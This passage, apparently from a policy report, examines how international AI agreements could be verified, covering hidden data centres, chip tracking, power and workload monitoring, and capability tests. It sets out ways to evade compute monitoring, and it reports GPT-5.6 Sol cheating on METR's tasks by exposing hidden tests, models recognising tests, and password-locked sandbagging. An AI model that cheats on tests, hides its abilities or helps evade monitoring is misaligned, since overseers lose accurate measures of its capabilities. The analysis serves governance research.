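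One way around the problem is confidential reporting, in which the inspected lab shows everything to a verifier that promises not to pass it on. In the example, if this reduced the potential leak from 10 points to 3, the lab could accept any m up to about 0.67. Companies already trust outside accountants with commercial secrets, and the EU's AI Office receives safety documents that the public never sees. Governments have more trouble finding a verifier that both sides trust, as Iraq's experience shows. Confidential reporting also means that the public has to rely on the verifier's word when the verifier accuses someone.

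Access can also grow in stages. Brundage suggests that rivals take turns sharing a little information as trust builds. This can take years, however, and a cheating party can cooperate until the stage that would expose it. Staged access should therefore suit routine checks better than an urgent accusation, unless the parties agree on dates for all the stages in advance. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors see in another way, by letting a factory cover sensitive equipment and remove papers unrelated to the inspection. A factory that restricts access must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that it isn't hiding a violation.

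In the third approach, the verifier publishes only its verdict. This leaks the least, but someone who distrusts the verifier has no reason to believe it. The parties could have a small panel, including an expert chosen by the accused, review all the evidence and vote publicly on the verdict. The verifier could also publish a digital fingerprint of the evidence with the verdict and release the evidence two years later. Training methods become outdated quickly, so most of the secrets in the evidence would have lost their value by then. Outsiders would have to wait, but the verifier would know that they would eventually see any evidence it had invented.

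Among companies, the best compromise is probably a confidential verifier with the right to publish its verdict and point out redactions. The United States and China have no such verifier and would have to start with the many facts that reveal little, such as the date of an incident, the name of the company that started the agent and whether a report arrived on time. For example, Australia needed only two dates to work out whether OpenAI had told it about the Medicare intrusion within 15 days, and neither date would help a rival train a better model.

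## How far the use of computing power can be observed

A forbidden training run has no victim to report it, so other parties learn of it only if they notice the chips in use, an insider talks, or a surprisingly good model appears months later. To attribute the breach correctly, they need to know where the chips are, who controls them and what they are computing. Outsiders can locate most large data centres and can often find out who owns the chips, but they usually can't tell what the chips are computing without going inside.

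### A run on 100,000 chips

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs of more than 10^26 FLOP, and a company secretly trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, but chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If 40 percent of their capacity does useful work, the total over about 7.8 million seconds is

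100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations,

or three times the limit. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts (kW) per chip, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts (MW), about as much as 115,000 American homes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a similar figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s.

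William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra in four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

### Finding the building

Outsiders can measure a site of this size without the owner's help. The research group Epoch AI studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia using satellite images, company statements and a model of how much power its cooling equipment could support. Its *Huawei Horinger* puts the site at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning its chips together are as fast as 81,000 H100s. At the same 40 percent utilisation, the site could complete the example run in about 111 days. Epoch AI concluded that one building was operating, based partly on coloured smears that the fans on its cooling towers left in an August 2026 image (*Satellite explorer*). Such smears appear when something moves while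 a satellite records one colour after another.

By September 2026, Epoch's database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). At its launch, 13 American sites accounted for about 15 percent (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). Epoch's analysts find candidate sites through news, satellite images and earlier research, then study them using permits and company disclosures (Epoch AI's *Methodology*). A government building a secret data centre would try to keep it out of most of these sources, though the sites that Epoch hasn't covered aren't necessarily secret.

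A cheat could also split the run among smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre can be before outsiders can no longer recognise it. The table applies the paper's findings to the example run.

| How the company splits the chips | Power per site | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 100,000 | 140 MW | A very large building with a matching power supply |
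| 10 sites of 10,000 | 14 MW | Cooling towers that are too big for the building |
| 100 sites of 1,000 | 1.4 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket |
| 1,000 sites of 100 | 140 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling equipment reveals the larger sites. A site with 10,000 chips can fit into about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers, which only 3 percent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have. One researcher's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW detection limit rests on this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

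Electricity records are less useful for finding smaller data centres. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, so investigators could check them one by one, but millions of customers draw around 100 kW. Investigators would also need help from the local power company, and a cheating government could forbid the company to give it.

Splitting the chips among several sites slows training, because the sites have to exchange data over long distances, and each site needs staff who might talk. The company also still needs 100,000 chips, which is why Scher and Thiergart recommend that inspectors mainly track chips and search for secret buildings as a supplement.

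Even a large site may go undetected if it is deliberately concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal. Governments have hidden large facilities before. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that Iran was building a second uranium enrichment plant, inside a mountain near Qom. Their intelligence agencies had watched the site for years. Iran had told international inspectors about it a few days earlier, and argued that its agreement with them hadn't required earlier notice. Nobody disputed whose plant it was, because it stood on an Iranian military base. Finding a hidden data centre would likewise identify the host state, but not necessarily the company using it or the government that paid for it.

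### Following the chips

Sales records help to show who owns a chip. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That would still be enough for ten runs like the one in the example.

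Fithian is more optimistic because AI chips leave long paper trails. He points out that a business that buys $10 million of computers will report them to the tax authorities to reduce its tax bill. These records would help inspectors find the chips of ordinary companies, but they would help much less with a government programme, because a government has no tax bill to reduce and can order officials to keep its purchases secret.

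Smuggling also makes chips harder to trace. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand restricted AI chips into China in 2024. Its middle estimate was 140,000, enough for the example run if a single buyer had collected them. The wide range shows how little outsiders knew. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, probably around 5,000 of them. They said workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

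Exporters are supposed to catch such schemes by checking their customers. According to Fudan University, American guidance requires them to confirm where a customer's money comes from, who ultimately owns the customer and whether it was in business before October 2022. The last check is meant to expose shell companies that smugglers set up after the first export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced as similar bills in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would go further and require controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location.

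One method is to time a message. A trusted server sends a question to the chip, which signs its reply with a secret code called a private key. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives within two thousandths of a second proves that the chip is no more than 300 km away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, argues that companies could add this check through a software update, and that it couldn't read the chip's work. The weak point is the key. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract it from today's chips and fake the location. A small device near the server could then answer while the chip trained a model on another continent. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a California research group that wants governments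 to halt the development of superintelligence.)

A chip's verified location would be useful evidence even if nobody knew what the chip was doing. If inspectors found a registered chip in a hidden building, its last declared owner would have to explain how it got there. The chip might have been stolen, but if owners were required to report missing chips within a week, failing to report the theft would be a breach.

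Knowing who owns a chip doesn't show who is using it, since cloud companies rent theirs out. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how Chinese companies use compute unless cloud firms have to identify their customers. According to the post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish how much their Chinese customers rent, if they track it at all. Investigators could therefore locate a data centre and identify its owner without knowing which company had trained a model there. The agreement's imputation clause determines which state is responsible for that company.

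### Telling training from permitted work

Most agreements would let companies keep running existing models, and the chips they use for this can usually train models too. But during training, power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm, because thousands of chips calculate at the same time, exchange results, and start again. Chips that answer users' questions have no common rhythm, because the questions arrive at random.

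*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether a meter at the edge of a site could detect the rhythm of AI training in the site's power use. The meter can do so in the basic case, but filtering out a narrow band of frequencies around the rhythm removes the signal and leaves everything else unchanged. An operator with suitable batteries or power equipment might do this on purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that power data alone also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation or financial modelling. It adds that software for classifying workloads works well in cooperative clouds, but that nobody had systematically tested it against operators trying to deceive it.

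Researchers have started to test whether measurements from chips can reveal what the chips are being used for, even when operators disguise the work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier that uses readings Nvidia chips already produce against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current entering a single H200 chip, including cases in which training was hidden inside work declared as serving users. These experiments are useful, but a verifier would have to apply either method to 100,000 chips in a building run by people who wanted the verification to fail.

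Hiding the run among permitted work could be easier than hiding a building. Suppose a company openly owns a million chips and says they all serve customers, but secretly uses a tenth of them for the run for 90 days. If a verifier can estimate the site's total work only to within 15 percent, the run fits inside the margin of error. If the company spreads the run over a year, the run takes only 2.5 percent of the chips' time.

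A verifier can do better by re-running samples of the declared work. The company keeps a log divided into equal blocks, and the verifier repeats 30 of them, chosen at random, on its own computers. If a tenth of the log is false and repeating a false block always exposes it, the verifier has a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. For the slower run, with only 2.5 percent of the log false, the chance falls to 53 percent, and the verifier would need to repeat about 120 blocks to raise it to 95 percent. Since the company produced the log, a false entry is evidence against it. However, AI chips don't always produce exactly the same output twice, so the parties would have to agree in advance how large a mismatch proves an entry false.

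Accountants could also help. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, 100,000 chips would earn about $430 million in 90 days. A company that claimed to be renting them out would have to show that income or fake the customers and their payments. A government-funded lab could do this faking more easily than a company with outside shareholders.

### The six layers of Baker and colleagues

Baker and colleagues combine such methods into a framework, which covers the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. They distinguish declared use of compute, which the owner has reported to the verifier, from undeclared use. For declared use, the verifier has to check that the company trained its models as it claims and that the models meet the rules. The verifier then has to show that there is no undeclared use, either in known data centres or at hidden sites.

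They propose six largely independent layers of verification. The table adds what each layer would reveal about the author of a breach.

| Layer | How it works | What it reveals about the author | Available in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips keep protected records of what they have run | Which chips ran the job and, through a chip register, who owns them | Partly, but a determined state could probably defeat them |
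| Network taps | Devices read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared job | Which cluster made a false declaration | No |
| Analog sensors | Meters check that the declared jobs account for all the computing | Which site did extra work, but not for whom | Only in early experiments |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations confidentially | Possibly who ordered the run | Yes, where the law protects them |
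| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Possibly who ordered the run | Yes, if the host state agrees |
| Intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Possibly who ordered it and who paid | Yes, but the agency may be unable to publish its evidence |

Human sources can identify the people behind a computing run. Devices such as power meters identify the hardware, but they can't show that a government ordered the run. A false record from a company's own cluster might therefore be enough to attribute a breach to a government under a strict responsibility clause, which doesn't require proof of fault, but not under a fault clause.

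Several layers help because a cheat must defeat all of them. If each of the six had an even chance of missing a violation, and their failures were unrelated, all six would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But sensors and taps cover only the chips they are attached to. At a hidden site, only the three layers that rely on people might apply, and on the same assumptions all three would miss the violation 12.5 percent of the time. Baker and colleagues want each completed layer to include some additional mechanism for dealing with hidden sites, but much of that work remains. They expect states to be able to get around the chip and sensor layers until research advances substantially.

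The failures may also be related, because a government that controls a chip factory could both weaken the chips' security features and tamper with locally made sensors. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices, which also reassures the inspected state that they aren't spying tools.

Monitoring devices can help even when they don't reveal a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and may presume that it conceals something worse, as happens in nuclear inspections. Unplugging a meter would count as such a refusal.

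### Inspectors in place of missing devices

Scher and Thiergart agree that most technical methods need years of research, but they are hopeful because letting inspectors into data centres can make up for much of the missing technology. Inspectors could count the chips by hand and install cameras to make sure none were removed. They could begin as soon as governments agreed.

An agreement could also limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A group that serves users sends out only text, which is a small amount of data, but groups that train a large model together have to exchange far more. A model with a trillion weights might require each group to share 2 trillion bytes after every training step, and training may take hundreds of thousands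 of steps. At a million bytes a second, enough for the text of many thousands of users, one exchange would take 23 days. Developers have found ways to exchange less data, but even with a hundredfold reduction, each exchange would take almost six hours.

With this method, inspectors check cables and network equipment and never have to read anyone's code. If they find a fast link that the rules forbid, they can attribute the breach to whoever runs the building. These checks would reveal much less than an inspection of training methods, so they should be easier to reconcile with the fears about secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe.

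The two reports differ partly in emphasis. Baker and colleagues look for evidence that a company can give without exposing its secrets, much of which requires new inventions. Scher and Thiergart rely more on access that a government can grant at once if it is worried enough. Physical access is the better choice for an agreement that has to start soon, but it depends on the host continuing to let inspectors in, and it does little about sites they don't know exist. Scher and Thiergart warn that a cheat could train across many medium-sized groups of perhaps 5,000 chips, so inspectors may have to visit fairly small sites.

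### A forbidden run gets smaller

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less compute. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. Halving every 8 months means efficiency improves nearly threefold a year, and halving every 5 months means it improves more than fivefold. The table shows how the example run changes if efficiency improves threefold or sixfold a year, with the same kind of chip and the same 90 days.

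| Years later | Chips needed at 3 times a year | Power | Chips needed at 6 times a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 140 MW | 100,000 | 140 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 47 MW | 17,000 | 23 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 16 MW | 2,800 | 4 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 5 MW | 460 | 0.6 MW |

After two years, reaching the same capability takes between 1/9 and 1/36 of the original compute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the site drops below 10 MW, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find, after about a year and a half. If it falls threefold a year, this takes about two years and five months. By the second year the run would also use less than 10^26 FLOP, so it would be legal under a fixed limit. The parties can lower the limit, but then they have to find smaller sites and supervise more companies.

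A pause might slow the development of new training methods, because researchers need chips to test them. Some proposals would also restrict the research itself, but this is hard to enforce because inspectors can look for new methods only on chips they monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that such inspections can't stop a government from developing a method in one secret data centre and using it in another.

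Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would permit the use of today's models, since they aren't catastrophically dangerous. If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every group of chips large enough to run it. Limits on training compute are therefore most useful before such a model exists.

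Chips also keep accumulating during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan works through an example in which a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their models, but compute still doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it needs only 5.7 months because it has so many more chips.

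The leader must discover the cheating and restart its own programme within that time. As that time shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring. Cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months, after which monitoring costs more than one of the countries gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. Gan's numbers come from a scenario with assumed payoffs, so they aren't a forecast. They also include only the resources monitoring uses, not the secrets it may expose, and adding those would probably shorten the period in which cooperation is worthwhile.

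### When permitted and forbidden uses look alike

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) explains these difficulties in general terms by comparing attempts to control modern military technologies. It argues that they depend on how easily an observer can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to search more closely when the uses look alike, and a close search exposes more secrets when the technology is deeply integrated, so agreements are hardest to reach when both are true.

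AI chips come close to this worst case. The same chip can be used to train a forbidden model and to answer customers' questions on the same day, and the data centers that house these chips also serve banks, hospitals and armies. Better sensors would help inspectors distinguish the two uses. Two recent proposals would reduce the need to distinguish them by changing the rules or the chips.

### MIRI's draft agreement

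In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Outside monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access. *Article VII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would require owners to switch off chips if inspectors couldn't establish what they were being used for.

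The 16-chip rule matters most for attribution because it makes unauthorised possession a breach in itself. An inspector who finds 500 unregistered chips in a warehouse doesn't have to prove that anyone trained a model on them. The rule resembles the requirement for separate ballast tanks on oil tankers, which inspectors could check without catching a ship polluting.

The low limits make small hidden sites matter more. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, but 1,000 chips would need only 29 days and would draw 1.4 MW, well below what satellites can reliably find. About 63 groups of 16 chips, each legal to own, would have the same total capacity if someone managed to train a model across them. The draft therefore depends on finding and registering almost all existing chips. Its supporters would use sales records, power data, informers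 and intelligence for this, and would track every new chip from the factory.

A country that stays outside the treaty can't breach it, however many models it trains, so the draft relies mainly on duties on the parties. They may not export AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-parties, and their citizens may not help with banned research anywhere. If a non-party acquired 50,000 new chips, investigators would look for the party that had let the chips leave its territory. Non-parties could still rent chips in member states, where inspectors would monitor what they ran, although *Article VI* on the same website allows for a complete ban.

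This works better for a small country without chip factories, which would depend on the treaty's members for chips, than for China, which could make some of its own. The draft therefore needs China as a founding member. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028, even if it smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could make for it. That would leave China far behind commercially, but Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, so 11 percent of its output could still be several times what the example run requires.

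MIRI argues that its coalition could pressure countries that refused to join, first with sanctions and in extreme cases by disabling their hardware. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. This requirement prevents a country from collecting chips under the treaty's protection and then leaving with them, but it also makes joining much riskier for a country that isn't sure the treaty will last. Scher and colleagues accept that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a treaty.

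### Chips that can't train

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, published a working paper on a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Chipmakers would switch from producing chips that can train frontier models to producing inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. In the strictest version, a factory builds an approved model's weights into the circuits, so the chip can't run anything else. Three of the researchers explain in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that such chips already exist. They sell poorly because developers replace their models so quickly, and a pause would remove that problem.

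In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, the proposal makes the permitted and forbidden uses distinguishable. Inspectors could examine a chip's design once and then test samples from the production line, without following every computation. If a new training chip appeared, there would also be few possible culprits, because few factories can make one. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a secret delivery would be difficult.

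How well inference-only chips prevent training depends on their design. In reinforcement learning, a common part of later training, a model makes many attempts at a task, and the developer then adjusts its weights towards the attempts that worked. Inference-only chips that accept new weights could produce the attempts, so only the adjustments would need training chips. If the attempts took 80 percent of the computing, a cheat would need to hide only a fifth as many training chips. A chip with fixed weights can't be used this way, because it can't run the adjusted model. But it becomes useless once people want a better model or discover a dangerous flaw in the approved one.

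Existing chips are a more immediate problem. A census that found 99 percent of the 20.2 million chips Epoch counted would miss about 200,000, twice as many as the example run needs. The supporters recognise that a pause may fail if the count isn't thorough enough. They also plan to phase out the old training chips as the new ones arrive, but until the old chips are gone, inspectors would have to check what they were computing.

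Whether the pause could last ten years depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improved 30 percent a year, the example run would need about 7,000 chips after ten years, and a cheat would still have to obtain and hide them. If efficiency continued to triple every year, the run would need only two.

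## How far model capabilities can be observed

Unlike a compute limit, a limit on ability wouldn't weaken every year as training methods improve. If governments fear that AI could help someone make a biological weapon, they can forbid models that could help, however little compute went into them. The level of measured ability at which such a ban or duty begins is called a capability threshold. But ability is much harder to measure than compute. Two honest inspectors who agree on how many chips a company used may still disagree about what its model can do.

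### Two proposals without numbers

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for regulation covered developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The Decoder reports that the company planned to eventually replace the compute threshold with a measure of capability.

In his November essay, Amodei preferred capability thresholds to caps on compute, according to Diario TI. The authorities could block a model's training or deployment if it reached a certain capability level without matching safety and security, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). A qualified agency would set the levels, and Amodei doesn't propose specific ones in the essay.

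Amodei's thresholds aren't ceilings, since a developer with good enough safeguards may pass them. This rewards safety work, which a compute cap doesn't. It also means an accuser must prove both that the model reached the threshold and that the safeguards were inadequate.

*People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's November proposal to limit how far AI may surpass people, is also about ability. Altman and Brockman argue that even a system with the right aims could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. The limits would change as people gained more trust in safety techniques and developed their own abilities. OpenAI suggests that before passing the first limit, a developer should mainly have to show that people can still monitor what its models are doing.

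A limit that changes can still be enforceable if someone publishes its current value. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a way to measure that value, but the company hasn't proposed a first one.

### Predicting text as a measure of ability

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, and if it always gave one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

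Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't propose that range as a limit. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a safety milestone, such as a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't define the milestone or specify how to measure it or who would verify it.

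Perplexity has some advantages for an agreement, since developers can measure it throughout pretraining and the result doesn't depend on how well a tester words a question. But log-perplexity is an average per token, so models that predict a text equally well can score differently if they divide it into different numbers of tokens. Suppose −log p adds up to 1,000 over a whole text for both lab A's model and lab B's, but A divides the text into 1,300 tokens and B into 1,600. A's log-perplexity is then 0.77 and B's is 0.625, so a ban on going below 0.7 would put only B in breach.

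Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that a simple per-token comparison would therefore make Anthropic look much closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove most of the difference if the agreement required it and every lab used the same text.

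Abilities that developers add after pretraining are harder to account for. Mint's *Explained* reports one of Pachocki's own reservations, that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* says that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar perplexity on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal.

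Labs would also have a reason to make their models look worse. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks a lab could easily raise a model's perplexity while barely reducing the abilities the lab cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that this is possible if the lab knows the test text, but considers perplexity harder to manipulate than most alternatives. A tester could therefore use unpublished text. OpenAI's published figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

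### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

An agreement could instead use a measure of practical work, such as METR's 50 percent time horizon. METR gives models more than 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. From the results, it estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

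METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it used code hidden in its trial submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

If an agreement forbade models with a time horizon above 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could be allowed or forbidden, depending on how the tester counted its cheating.

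| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Kept |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Broken |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Broken |

An invented example shows how the treatment of cheating can change a model's estimated time horizon. A model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves four legitimately, cheats on three and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40 percent, so its time horizon is probably below 16 hours. If the tester leaves out the tasks on which the model cheated, the rate is four out of seven, or 57 percent, which puts the horizon above 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 percent and the horizon is higher still.

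Each method has a reasonable defence. A model that copies an answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, so OpenAI could argue for the lowest figure. A rival could argue for a higher one, because breaking into the test's hidden files is itself a dangerous ability. Under METR's usual rule, a lab could benefit from a model that cheats, because cheating lowers the model's score.

Agreeing on the rule in advance would remove this argument, but not the statistical uncertainty. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate extends well above 24 hours, and the interval around the 71-hour estimate starts well below 24 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged from other test results and the general trend that the model wasn't significantly more capable than the best existing models.

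### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The software around a model also affects its score. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which models have to figure out how unfamiliar interactive puzzles work. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the information a model keeps available while it works. If an agreement had set a limit of 80 percent, only the second result would have been a breach.

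The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair one for comparing models. A safety agreement should probably give more weight to the higher one, because people who use a model for something dangerous will choose the software that works best. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) notes that a system's abilities increasingly depend on this surrounding software and on the compute used to run the system. It concludes that laws should regulate the large companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models.

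The software used with a model also complicates attribution. Suppose a model is below the agreement's capability limit when its developer releases it, and a year later a student writes software that takes it above the limit. It is hard to attribute a breach to either of them, because the developer has done nothing new and the student never signed the agreement. Drafters could hold the developer responsible only for what the model can do with the best software the developer had or could buy at the time of the test, and set the limit low enough to allow for later improvements.

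### What a low score can prove

A model that completes a dangerous task is capable of it, but one that fails is not necessarily incapable, because the tester may have worded the task badly, allowed too few attempts or been blocked by the model's safeguards. A test score is therefore a minimum estimate of what the model can do. A verified recording of a model planning a forbidden attack gives an accuser strong evidence, while a hundred failed attempts are only weak evidence of a company's innocence.

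Testers can get closer to measuring a model's maximum capability if they are allowed to train the model as well as question it. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues taught models to hide an ability unless a request contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often restored the ability without the password. An agreement should therefore let testers do some training of their own.

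Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models could distinguish test conversations from ordinary use much better than chance, but less well than people. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. This doesn't prove that any model held back, but METR warns that if later models misbehave less often in tests, they may simply have learned to avoid detection.

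Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. Their software recognised official emissions tests and fully switched on the pollution controls only then. On American roads, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the difference in 2014 by driving cars fitted with portable instruments. Volkswagen offered technical explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its 2016 models without a proper explanation.

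Researchers could test Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads, and regulators could withhold an approval the company needed. An AI tester can partly copy the road test by giving a model requests that look like those of real customers. But regulators in most countries can't withhold approval for a model, because developers don't need anyone's approval to release one.

Volkswagen's engineers had written software to cheat emissions tests, which proved intent. An AI model might learn to underperform on capability tests without anyone at the developer intending it. An agreement can hold the developer responsible anyway, but an accuser would still have to show what the model can actually do.

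### Models that stay inside the company

A company may have a more capable model than any it sells. Thezvi notes that OpenAI's perplexity graph includes an unreleased model ahead of GPT-6.2. The public could see this only because OpenAI chose to publish the graph. A developer could obey a limit on released models and still use a much stronger one for its own research, which is the use that matters most for an agreement meant to slow self-improving AI.

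Under Amodei's proposals, developers would assess the risks when they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and an authority could stop either activity, according to Mynavi News. However, the authority would first need to know that the model existed.

Outsiders also depend on companies to learn how much of the research AI is already doing. In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate, based on ratings by its own models, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research, up from less than 1 percent in February. If an agreement capped this share at half, a company could stay below the cap by changing what it counted as leading. The compute that a company's AI agents use for research would be easier to verify, because an inspector could check the reported amount against data centre records.

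Stein-Perlman has a more basic objection to limits on capability. A lab could stay below the threshold while it kept discovering better training methods, then leap far ahead when the limit ended. If China stole those methods, he adds, the pause would probably end suddenly. He would rather cap compute or delay the release of new models. This is a good objection, but better methods weaken a compute cap too. Since a cap would at least slow the research, using both kinds of limit would be safer than relying on a capability threshold alone.

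### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Many of these disputes arise because nobody has fixed the conditions of the test. An agreement could name the tester and specify the following:

- which tasks the tester will use, or how it will choose new ones
- what software and how much compute the model gets, and how many attempts
- how the tester counts cheating, and when there is too much of it for a valid result
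- whether the tester may train the model and switch off its safeguards
- when the tester must publish its verdict.

The tester should be able to rate a model "above" the capability threshold, "below" it or "can't tell", and the agreement should specify what happens after each result. GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have been rated "can't tell". The tester could then repair the tasks that the model had exploited and test it again while the developer waited, so a lab would no longer benefit from a model that cheats.

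The tester also needs the right to publish. METR examined GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality contract that required it to get OpenAI's approval for its report. OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR says both sides understood that the review was only meant to protect secrets, and that the review changed none of METR's conclusions. It also cautions the public not to treat the work as formal oversight.

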